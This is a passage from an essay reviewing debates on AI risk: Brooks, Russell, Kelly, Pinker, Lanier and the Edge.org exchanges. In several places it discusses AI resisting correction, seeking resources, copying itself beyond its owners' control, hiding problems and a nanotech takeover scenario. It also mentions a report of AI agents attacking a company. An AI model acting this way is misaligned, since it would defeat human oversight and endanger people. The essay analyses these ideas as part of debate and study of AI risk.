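He then attacked what he called "exponentialism", the assumption that a steep curve will continue. When raising money for his laboratory, he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod costing up to $400 had. It doubled from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 the next year, and reached 160 in 2007. Ten more yearly doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256 and cost far more than $400. Once the device could hold any reasonable person's music and videos, there was no reason to keep doubling its storage.

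Brooks said an exponential ends when it reaches a physical limit or when there is no economic reason to continue. Knowing this isn't enough to predict when a particular curve will stop. By his own account, the doubling of components on a chip lasted fifty years, so a sceptic who predicted its end in any given year would nearly always have been wrong. The iPod is also a poor comparison for machine intelligence in one respect, since customers ran out of music to store, but it is hard to imagine companies running out of problems they would like a machine to solve. Brooks called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", thirty years in the making, and said no law determines how often such events occur. That is true, but several might still come close together.

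The sixth error, which Brooks illustrated with Hollywood films, is to imagine the present world with one new thing in it. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a paper newspaper. Brooks thought that people who fear a sudden takeover make the same mistake. He wrote that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any evil superintelligence, and merely grumpy ones before those, and that people would change both the machines and the world along the way.

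This describes gradual progress well, but an intelligence explosion is by definition not gradual, and Brooks gave no estimate of how fast machines might improve one another. People would also have to respond to the grumpy machines by studying why they misbehaved and how to prevent it, which is close to the work he had dismissed in 2014 as an immense waste of time.

### How long the world takes to change

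Brooks has returned most often to the last of the seven errors, overestimating how quickly new technology is deployed. Software companies can release a new feature within hours because another copy costs almost nothing. Physical equipment costs money and lasts for decades. The US Air Force was still flying bombers built in 1962, and Brooks had seen factories running Windows 3.0, released in 1990. Most factories, including new ones, relied on a type of controller introduced in 1968, which engineers still programmed as if it were a box of electromagnetic relays. On the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for technicians who could program controllers this way.

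Brooks quantified the argument in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Excitement about it can spread in months. Wide adoption usually takes another twenty years or more, even for software. Linux development began in 1991, for example, and by his account Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use. He thinks people go wrong when they mistake the speed of one process, usually the excitement, for the speed of another.

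A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, that everyone had made it about his earlier examples too, and that there was no reason to assume it now. But the reader's question was factual, and adoption figures could answer it. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks himself admits that he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches increased by 38 per cent a year for eight years. He considers this exceptional for a complex technology, but it involved heavy hardware, which he argues is the slowest case.

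Slow adoption is strong evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about loss of control. In a January 2025 review quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks denied that coding was about to disappear as a job or that programs were about to replace scientists, and both occupations still exist. But a single copy of the machine Bostrom fears, running in one data centre, would be enough for people to lose control if it could reach the internet and outplan the people guarding it. Old equipment would still limit what such a machine could do directly, since nobody can take over a box of relays remotely.

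### Knowing about harm and caring about it

Brooks also had an argument that doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. He found it incoherent to imagine a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it, yet unable to understand that it was causing those people problems. A program would have to understand people very well to subvert their society.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell accepts that the machine in Brooks's scenario would understand that its plan harms people, but he denies that this understanding would protect them. If the best plan for reaching the goal harms people, whoever set the goal left out something people value. The goal therefore gives the machine no reason to reject the plan, even if it knows about the harm.

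Suppose a company gives a machine one goal, to maximise the company's profits over the next year. The machine works out that dumping chemicals in a river is cheap and that people downstream will fall ill. It needs this knowledge to predict when they will complain and how long a lawsuit would take. Understanding the victims better would help it avoid getting caught. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the book's chief worry as machines that achieve exactly the goals people set, including goals they would regret.

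Russell's reply applies the orthogonality thesis to a single sentence of Brooks's, and it is logically sound. A fraudster can understand what a victim wants without wanting it too. But the reply depends on the machine having a fixed goal that omits something important. Brooks's intuition works better against the crudest stories, in which a machine misreads a request by taking it too literally. A system that understands people well can tell that "make a profit" doesn't mean "poison the river", and engineers might be able to build one that acts on that understanding. Russell wants something similar, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and tries to find out, but he doesn't expect it to happen by itself.

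Brooks and Russell disagree less about timing than one might expect. Russell wrote in Scientific American that there are probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines, and that solving the safety problem well enough seems feasible but not easy. He objected to colleagues who dismiss the problem, including those who propose switching the machines off, which he argued a superintelligent machine would anticipate. So even if Brooks is right that the machines are decades away, Russell has a reason to start work now.

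### Eight years of scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will just have turned 95. For most, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. For some, he predicted that it would happen by a given year, and for a few he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. The outcomes below come from his January 2026 scorecard and his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

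| Prediction | Date he gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models became the big thing in 2023, and he counts this as correct |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo had a service that looked like this in San Francisco by January 2025, but remote staff help its cars |
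| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so he has already called this correct |
| A talking assistant that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Laboratory demonstration not before 2023, in use by 2025 | He decided in January 2026 that he had been too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, product not before 2030 | He knew of no demonstration by mid-2026 |
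| Cargo on Mars for people to use later | Not before 2026 | Nobody has sent any, and he says he was far too optimistic |

Brooks grades his own forecasts, and he called an earlier edition, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, a "self appraisal". The effect of judging himself shows in some of the grades. He acknowledges that he foresaw neither language models nor their abilities, only that something "beyond deep learning" would arrive at about that time. But the same scorecard describes language models as many-layered networks of the usual kind, which makes it doubtful that they meet that description. He was perhaps too hard on himself about the talking assistant. He wanted it to have a memory separate from the text of the current conversation, and some chatbots could already refer to earlier conversations by then.

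Brooks's prediction about taxis with free choice of destination matters most for judging his caution, because on a plain reading they arrived eight years earlier than he predicted. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases, where a company appears to deliver what it promised but depends on people in the background. He has evidence for the distinction. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but many sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A month earlier, Brooks had stood in the road outside his house and three times walked towards an empty Waymo to stop it squeezing past a lorry with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. Still, passengers can now cross the city in a car with nobody at the wheel, and a remote adviser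 who occasionally answers a question isn't a driver, so a neutral judge might well have marked his prediction wrong.

The format also favours him, because a prediction that something won't happen before 2028 comes true if it happens in 2040 or never. In mid-2026 he judged seven more predictions before their deadlines, which left nineteen open. Still, his predictions were more accurate than those of the people he was arguing with. He keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars by industry executives. Eighteen have reached their deadlines, and none of those came true, even late.

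Brooks's record of predictions gives good reason to trust him about how long it takes to deploy machines in streets and homes. It is little evidence about superintelligence, because hardly any of the predictions concern what a machine without a body can work out. The predictions closest to that subject are still unresolved. He doesn't expect an AI that exists continuously, as a mouse does, before 2030, or a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. He doesn't expect to live to see one that understands people as a six-year-old does.

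### Touch and the humanoid robots

In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade to 2036. The boldest is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He gave his reasons in the September 2025 essay on humanoids, written while investors were putting billions into such robots. He wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

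Brooks began with touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can see the match and her muscles work normally. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has anything comparable.

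Two leading companies, Figure and Tesla, planned to train their robots on video of people doing chores. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data because video shows where the fingers are but not what they feel. Supporters of the plan point to speech recognition, image labelling and language, where large networks learned from examples and beat carefully designed programs. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a form that suited human senses or human language. Speech systems, for instance, divide sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

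He also suspects that the companies are teaching the wrong thing. Their systems usually learn what to do next from current sensor readings, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In January 2026 he described the same failing using a distinction he had drawn in 1991. A machine is situated if it responds to the current state of the world, and embodied if it has a body whose actions affect what it senses. A talking robot head with expressive features is situated but hardly embodied. He thinks developers are treating walking robots the same way, as "apps with legs and arms", and leaving out weight and force.

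Researchers in robot learning have a serious answer to Brooks's objection about data. In a 2019 essay that Brooks quotes, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that methods with built-in human knowledge eventually lose to general ones that make better use of computing power. On this view, engineers should collect more data and let the network discover what matters. This approach has had some success. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, reports that robots without a sense of touch can learn to fold a towel after a person has guided them through the task hundreds of times. They can do this because folding needs a precision of only one to three centimetres. Others are trying to collect the touch data that Brooks says is missing. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels some of the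 forces while the system records the contact. If such methods scale up, Brooks will have been right that the data was lacking, but the problem will have been temporary.

Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, answered Brooks point by point, and Brooks printed the reply beneath the scorecard. Brooks had written that humanoids hadn't been shown doing practical work, couldn't get up after a fall and couldn't recharge themselves. Hurst wrote that Digit does all three, and that customers have paid it to move more than 140,000 plastic bins. But he agreed with Brooks on the larger claims. Digit has simple grippers, people can't safely touch it, and Hurst expects humanoids to stay out of homes for a decade or more. He doesn't know of any robot hand that could physically match human dexterity, even if someone knew how to control it. Both men have a commercial interest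 in the question, since Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

Forecasts still differ widely. Scientific American contrasts Brooks's ten-year estimate with that of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away". According to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*, the firm Sharpa has begun mass-producing a hand that senses force and detects slipping objects, the kind of hardware Brooks asked for. But Sharpa says that dexterity to compete with humans in the real world is "still far off". In mid-2026, Brooks knew of no robot that could reliably do even one task in caring for an old person, such as helping her out of bed.

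### Proofs without hands

Machines without bodies can reason at a high level in at least some fields. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Language models have since moved on to research mathematics, and they also write large amounts of working software. These results don't rest on the lowered standards that Lanier complained of.

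Brooks could answer that the mathematicians and programmers whose work these systems learned from all had bodies. That is true, and his own essay on hands suggests why a machine without a body could still learn from their work. People have written down their reasoning for thousands of years, but nobody has written down what a match feels like between two fingers. On this explanation, machines are better at proofs than at handling objects because of what people have recorded. That gap doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, and it could close if someone learns to record touch.

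For now the gap offers some protection. As long as Brooks is right about robots, a machine that tried to do without people would still need them to repair power lines and replace broken chips. But it could persuade or pay people to do this work without telling them what it is for. The protection may also end sooner than his time scales suggest, because his ten to twenty years from idea to demonstration come from a history in which people did all the research. A machine that is good at mathematics and programming could work on controlling robot hands, though it would still have to wait for someone to build and test them.

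## The Edge.org exchanges of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the argument about superintelligence reached a much wider public. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Jaron Lanier respected Hawking and Musk but thought the whole conversation was confused. On 14 November Edge published his answer, a talk called "The Myth of AI".

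The eighteen people who commented in the Reality Club raised many of the objections then in circulation. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, cited the arguments in the exchange as "broadly representative" of those it had seen against the importance of AI risk.

### The myth and the translators

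Lanier said he loved research on techniques such as face recognition, and he had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work in that field. He used "the myth" to mean the belief that such techniques are leading to a new form of life, superior to people and dangerous to them. He suggested that real AI would probably be less of a threat than AI as a "fake thing", and spent most of the talk on the damage the belief does.

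Some of the damage falls on researchers. They or their sponsors promise too much, the promises fail, and funding and careers collapse in what the field calls an AI winter. Lanier also thought the myth made people too respectful of software that recommends what to watch, buy or read. He said Netflix's recommendations mainly distracted customers from how few films it could stream.

Suppose a shop's website puts a book at the top of the page and 30% of customers buy it. The site records that customers like the book, although some bought it only because it was at the top. If the site learns from those purchases, it is partly learning from the effect of its own recommendation. Lanier said that nobody could tell where measurement ended and manipulation began, and he expected "a rise of nonsense" more than a rise of evil. A company can better estimate what customers like by hiding its recommendations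 from a random group of them, but those customers have still seen recommendations elsewhere for years.

Lanier's main example was automatic translation. For three decades researchers had tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using their dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching phrases in a new document against a huge collection of human translations. Because slang and current events change every day, the companies that run these services need new examples every day. They take them from millions of translators, who mostly don't know about it and aren't paid for it. Translators' pay and prospects were falling, but Lanier rejected the common comparison of such workers to buggy-whip makers, whom the car made unnecessary, because the services could not work without translators.

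Lanier rejected the defence that translators benefit too because they get free services, arguing that a civilisation can't run on informal benefits. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on the day his child is ill, and people invented employment, savings and property to protect themselves against such days. He compared talk of "helping the AI" to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when the priests are the ones who gain, with the owners of the biggest computers as the priests of the digital economy.

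This is a strong argument about money, and it applies even more widely to later language models, which learned from vast amounts of text that people had written for other reasons. But it does not show that such systems are harmless, since a program can learn chess from human games and then beat everyone who played them.

### Killer drones and who sends them

Lanier then turned to the fear that AI will destroy people. He asked his listeners to imagine a cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of them and kill people at random. In another, a computer program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier said the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the device through which a decision has physical effects. Society therefore has to stop killer drones from spreading, whoever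 or whatever sends them. He thought people in technology talked about runaway AI because they didn't want to face this political problem.

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, replied to several commenters in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. He addressed Lanier's drone argument only in a note, comparing it to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence.

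Lanier's thought experiment is flawed because he stipulates that the program does "exactly the same thing" as the teenagers, which rules out any difference that intelligence could make. If the police seized every drone, a group of teenagers might give up, while a much more capable planner might find another weapon or pay somebody to make one. Still, Lanier's advice is useful against both. Bostrom later suggested that only a few closely monitored companies should synthesise DNA, which would control an actuator and hinder both a human terrorist and a hostile machine.

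Lanier also said no algorithm was good enough to run such an attack "for the time being". That was a reasonable description of 2014, but it gives no reason to think algorithms would never become good enough.

### Was it all Moore's law?

Lee Smolin, a theoretical physicist, was puzzled that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law". Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in his comment, which he also posted on his blog as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He had asked AI researchers whether the performance of their systems was improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in two inputs, processors and data, but not in intelligence, because nobody could measure it. Kelly concluded that AI was improving steadily and that people would have decades to deal with any problems.

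Muehlhauser replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom's institute at Oxford relied on Moore's law. He said that some parts of AI had progressed quickly and others hadn't, and that most had no data that could be plotted as a curve. He pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. He and Bostrom thought it would probably take longer. They wanted research to start early because they expected the safety problem to be harder than climate change and to need several decades of preparation. He wrote that thousands of people were already working on climate change but only a handful on the safety of advanced AI.

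So Smolin was criticising an argument that Bostrom hadn't made, though others had. Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil had both reasoned from faster chips to intelligent machines, and anyone who had followed the debate in Wired would have met the argument there. Stuart Russell conceded in his comment that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially "blunt applications of Moore's law".

Kelly was right that intelligence has no agreed unit, but it didn't follow that there was plenty of time. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 8 per cent of words wrong one year, then 4, 2 and 1 per cent in the next three. Its error rate halves every year, which is exponential improvement, but its accuracy rises from 92 to 96, 98 and 99 per cent, which looks like slowing progress. If the same record can look exponential or slowing depending on the scale, the lack of an exponential curve is weak evidence of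 how long people have.

### Clever without being ambitious

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, accused those who fear robot takeovers of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection produced a primate with certain drives, so there is no reason to expect a machine to have the same drives merely because it is clever.

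Muehlhauser was glad that Pinker agreed with the orthogonality thesis, since it was one of Bostrom's premises. MIRI didn't expect machines to be megalomaniacs either. It worried that even a machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi would have a reason to take resources and disable anyone who might interrupt it, a problem known as instrumental convergence. Pinker had explained why a machine need not seek power for its own sake, but he hadn't addressed the case where it seeks power as a means to another goal.

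Pinker and Russell returned to the subject in 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. They again agreed that intelligence doesn't give a system any particular goals. Pinker cited David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, but added that reasoning can still push people towards fairness. Someone who wants to persuade others can't insist that only his interests count, because everyone else can say the same about theirs.

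This works, in Pinker's words, "as soon as our interests depend on how others treat us". It explains well why people of roughly equal power learn to bargain. But a machine far more capable than everyone around it might not depend on how they treat it, in which case it would have no reason to bargain.

### Correcting the machine

Kelly considered unwelcome decisions by machines an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, AIs had "not yet made a decision that its human creators have regretted". If one did, people would change its algorithm, and they would keep correcting machines as they correct one another. Muehlhauser's counterexample was Knight Capital, a firm whose automated trading programs nearly bankrupted it. Kelly might have answered that this was ordinary faulty software. His original claim became harder to defend in August 2026, when OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably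 attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

Such cases don't refute Kelly's general view, because he expected machines to make big mistakes and wanted people to learn from them. His plan works as long as people notice a mistake, survive it, and can still change the program.

Kelly thought it very unlikely that people would lose the ability to change an AI. He argued that engineers would have no good reason to build a program nobody could alter, and that even a villain would find one a nuisance. An AI might make itself unalterable, but Kelly didn't see what it would gain by this. He thought it was just as likely to let anyone edit it, or to decide to merge with human willpower.

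Muehlhauser replied that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Almost any goal therefore gives it a reason to resist changes, unless it trusts whoever is making them to do a better job than it could. This is why Kelly's scenarios aren't equally likely. A machine calculating pi and a machine running a factory both have a reason to stop strangers from rewriting them, and only a machine with an unusual goal would have a reason to allow it.

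Kelly came close to making this argument himself. He observed that, apart from a few yogis, people can't easily reprogram their own minds. He guessed that evolution had made this difficult because such tampering was harmful, and wrote that AIs might need "the same self-protection". If so, an AI would benefit from being hard to alter after all.

The human case also limits Muehlhauser's reply. Russell pointed out in the 2020 conversation that people are not born with the preferences they have as adults. Standard theories of rational choice don't explain why an agent would willingly go through a process that changes its goals, yet people do so all the time. A planner with a fixed goal has reason to protect it, but engineers may be able to build machines whose goals stay open to change, and Russell was trying to work out how.

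A machine also doesn't have to be unhackable to be dangerous. Kelly wrote that an unhackable system would be an incredible achievement for human engineers, though perhaps possible one day. But a hackable machine could still escape correction by copying itself to computers that its owners don't control, or by concealing a problem until they could no longer do much about it.

The end of Kelly's comment is closer to the safety researchers' views than its title suggests. He wrote that without human teaching, machines would be "scary, even with minimal levels of smartness". He wanted people to teach them ethics and common sense, and to welcome the task because it would expose how muddled human ethics are. He thought human drivers had no better answer than a robotic car to the question of whether to hit a child or a group of adults. Russell wanted much the same work done, and was more worried about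 what would happen if nobody did it.

### Hours or centuries

Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", came after most of the others, and Muehlhauser added a note to his own reply recommending it. Russell opened with the physicist Leo Szilard going home after a uranium fission experiment in March 1939 with "very little doubt" that the world was headed for grief. He then went back to 1933, when Szilard thought of the chain reaction within a day of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Rodney Brooks had put dangerous AI centuries away, and Russell answered that the crucial idea sometimes comes within hours of an expert calling something "impossible".

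The hours cover only the time it took Szilard to have the idea. He needed more than five years to get to the experiment of 1939, and the first bombs came six years after that. The story is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that a discovery is centuries away, but it doesn't show that one is near. The Future of Life Institute quotes a later article in which Russell and a co-author used the story again, along with the Chernobyl accident, to warn against claiming either that a powerful technology will never arrive or that it carries no risk.

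Russell took the phrase "miracle of understanding" from another commenter, Nathan Myhrvold, who had been Microsoft's first chief technology officer. In March 2025, Myhrvold told an audience in Seattle that AI still couldn't create a new abstract concept, give it meaning and reason about it, GeekWire reported. He thought people would solve this, but that it would take at least one more miracle, and at various times he had thought three to five. It is hard to predict a date from such a count, because miracles have taken anywhere from one day, in Szilard's case, to generations.

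Most of Russell's comment is about what could go wrong if the machines are built. His concern was their ability to make high-quality decisions, not whether they would become conscious or evil. He judged a decision's quality by how well its expected results score on an objective specified by a human designer. That objective may not match what people value, and a capable enough system will try to keep running and acquire resources in order to pursue it.

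He stated the first problem mathematically. A system that controls n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values, which is bad if people care about any of those.

A machine might divide 100 units of water between farms and a river, with *x* units going to the farms and *y* staying in the river. If its objective is to maximise crops, which grow in proportion to *x*, it gives the farms all 100 units and the river dries up. If the designer adds a term for the river, so that the machine maximises *x* + 10√*y*, the best choice is *y* = 25, which scores 75 + 50 = 125, compared with 100 for draining the river. The machine is equally capable in both cases, and the river survives in the second because the designer remembered to include it in the objective.

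The example also shows why Russell wrote "often" rather than "always". The river is harmed because the farms can use its water. If a neglected variable doesn't affect the objective, the machine has no reason to change it. But a machine that can act on the whole economy will have uses for many things, and Russell noted that a system connected to the internet could do irreversible harm.

Russell thought disaster was avoidable. He called regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected, and wanted the field to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. He hoped AI researchers would come to see alignment as part of their subject, as fusion researchers see containment. Proving alignment would be difficult, since nobody has a mathematical definition of human values. Kelly had noticed a related difficulty, predicting that most of the friction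 over AI would come from disagreement about what is acceptable.

### The question of ownership

Many of the commenters and their critics were arguing about different kinds of machine. Smolin and Pinker imagined one that becomes conscious because its chips are fast enough, or that wants to rule. Russell and Muehlhauser meant one that competently pursues a badly chosen objective. Kelly counted Lanier among those who had raised an alarm about AI, though Lanier was alarmed by the people who believed in AI.

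Some of the disagreement came from the word "AI" itself. Lanier complained that it refers both to a set of useful techniques and to a mythology, and that nobody had separate words for them. A few weeks later, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) made a similar complaint from the other side. It argued that someone who associates AI with films imagines mad scientists, while someone whose job is testing image software imagines naive technophobes, and neither has to consider what Bostrom claimed.

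One commenter, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, brought the two halves of the debate together. She agreed with Bostrom that the benefits and the perils were equally real, and wanted ethicists, lawyers and many others to take part in a slow inquiry into what smart machines should do. Muehlhauser wrote that he agreed most with McCorduck's paragraph.

Muehlhauser, Kelly and Russell did not address Lanier's point about ownership. Muehlhauser's note answered him only on actuators, Kelly answered him only on the meaning of "AI", and Russell wrote about the values of the human race as a whole. Lanier would have asked who employs a machine's designer. A translation service can do what its owner wants and still use translators' work without paying for it. Making machines do what their designers intend would not solve that problem, and could make it worse, because a machine that does what its owner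 wants is worth more to that owner. Paying every translator would not correct a badly chosen objective, either.

Lanier objected that people who say progress is accelerating don't know how far they have to go, so they can't know that they will arrive soon. He was right, but the same uncertainty meant he couldn't rule out that they would.

### The question for 2015

Each year Brockman put one question to Edge's contributors, and in January 2015 he published their answers to "What do you think about machines that think?" His prompt quoted Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and asked whether machines would expect civil rights. io9's *Edge Asks The Intellects* counted 182 answers. The Edge page header above the psychologist John Tooby's answer, *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), gives 192, so Brockman may have added some later. A book of the answers followed,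 and The Marginalian (2015) lists the musician Brian Eno and Danny Hillis among its contributors.

Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, noted that contributors didn't see one another's answers before submitting, so the answers are less of a debate than the Reality Club comments. MIRI later excerpted the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Four of the writers were MIRI advisers or staff, and the rest disagreed widely.

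Hillis, a founder of the Long Now Foundation, had told Joy fifteen years earlier that people would get used to gradual change. He now wrote that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power" and smarter than people. He thought people already had experience with such things, because they design governments and corporations to serve the common good, but design them imperfectly, and over time the organisations develop goals of their own. This is close to Russell's argument. It is also more hopeful than it may sound, since people have lived with corporations for centuries. But the people in a corporation can refuse an order or resign, and a machine may have no such people inside it.

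Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and MIRI adviser, reached a similar prediction from theory. He had studied systems that act roughly rationally and repeatedly improve themselves, and found that most have the tendencies Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, as well as a reason to copy themselves. He expected such systems to act on these tendencies in harmful ways unless designers carefully built in human values.

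In *Yes, But* (2015), the physicist Neil Gershenfeld called the extremes of the argument a sign of the "impending irrelevance of this debate". He argued that new technologies grow exponentially, but people overlook the early doublings because the numbers are small. By the time the growth seems revolutionary, it is usually about to level off into an S-shaped curve. Extreme hopes and fears accompany this stage, and he said this was happening to AI in 2015.

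Many technologies follow such a curve, but it is hard to tell from the early part where the top is. On the standard version of the curve, something that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling is still growing at 99 per cent of its original rate, so its growth looks almost the same as growth without a ceiling. AI kept advancing long after Gershenfeld thought the limits were arriving, and the debate became more prominent.

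Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, proposed a way to prevent an intelligence explosion. He said one would require a system to take four steps: run experiments on the world, discover simplifying structures that make hard problems manageable, design new machines and algorithms, and give those machines the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. He concluded that engineers could prevent an explosion by limiting what an automated designer can give the machines it creates, as they limit resources whenever they test new software.

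Dietterich's answer is unusually practical. He dismissed the idea that a devious machine might talk people into giving it more resources, calling it good science fiction. But people might hand over the resources without any persuasion, because a developer who keeps strict limits has less capable machines than a rival who relaxes them. Vernor Vinge had made the same argument about rules for machines.

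Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, began with an observation by Hume, whom Pinker would later cite, that statements about how the world is don't by themselves establish how it ought to be. Yudkowsky compared a galaxy full of diverse and mostly happy minds with one that a machine has turned into paperclips. He argued that for any mind that prefers the happy galaxy, someone could specify another that prefers the paperclips, and intelligence wouldn't change its preference. He thought people had to get the first sufficiently advanced AI's objective right if they wanted the happier galaxy, though he didn't want to keep machines as slaves for ever. Pinker found the gap between intelligence and goals reassuring because a clever machine needn't want to rule, but it alarmed Yudkowsky because such a machine needn't care about people.

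Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and co-author with Russell of the standard AI textbook, questioned how much intelligence can do. He wrote that I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a machine thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either.

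He also pointed out that some problems need too much computation for any intelligence to solve. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the number of possibilities to check, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since ten doublings make 1,024. This limits what a superintelligence could achieve, but a machine in conflict with people would only need better solutions than theirs, not perfect ones.

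## Kevin Kelly on why thinking alone does not produce progress

Peter Norvig doubted that a machine thinking a thousand times faster than he did could sort out the Middle East. Kevin Kelly had already made a more general version of this argument in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that thinkism doesn't work, so his readers needn't worry about the singularity in their lifetime.

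Kelly conceded far more than Rodney Brooks did. He saw nothing in the universe or in human minds that would stop people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and thought they could probably build a smarter one. He thought it might well emerge by 2045 or long before, and he bet that Google would produce it. He disagreed with Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge about what would happen next.

### The day after

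Kelly imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. "What happens the next day?" he wrote. "Answer: not much." He contrasted this with a scenario from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in which the machine takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. It solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more hours, then emails rush orders to laboratories that make custom short proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device that can build better nanotechnology.

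Kelly thought that expecting a superintelligence to make discoveries by thinking alone confused intelligence with work. Nobody knows how cells age, and reading every biology paper wouldn't reveal it, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, and on living things these take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A superhuman machine would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask, he wrote, but the speed of physical processes would often limit how fast it could make progress.

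One step of the scenario has since come close to happening, though nobody has made the self-assembling factory it describes. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. This counts against Kelly to some extent, because the program used existing data to find answers that biologists had been getting through slow experiments. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over half a century, and intelligence alone could not have replaced that data.

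In a shorter post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly wrote that intelligence is overrated even among scientists, since persistent ones sometimes succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. But persistence is an odd argument against machines, because a program can repeat a procedure ten thousand times.

### What a simulation leaves out

Kelly argued that simulations would not remove the need for slow experiments. In 2008 he wrote that somebody would still have to check a simulation against real cells, at the speed of real cells. In a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, he added that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. Adding detail slows it down, he argued, and a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does.

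That is probably true, but people rarely need a complete simulation. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead in seconds. They leave out nearly everything about the Moon except its size and motion, because the rest makes almost no difference to the answer. Nobody knows yet which details of a cell can be left out, and finding out takes experiments. So Kelly's argument is strong for subjects that people understand poorly, and it weakens as they learn more.

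### Three times faster, or a hundred

A simple formula makes the disagreement exact. Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on experiments, and a machine does the thinking *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

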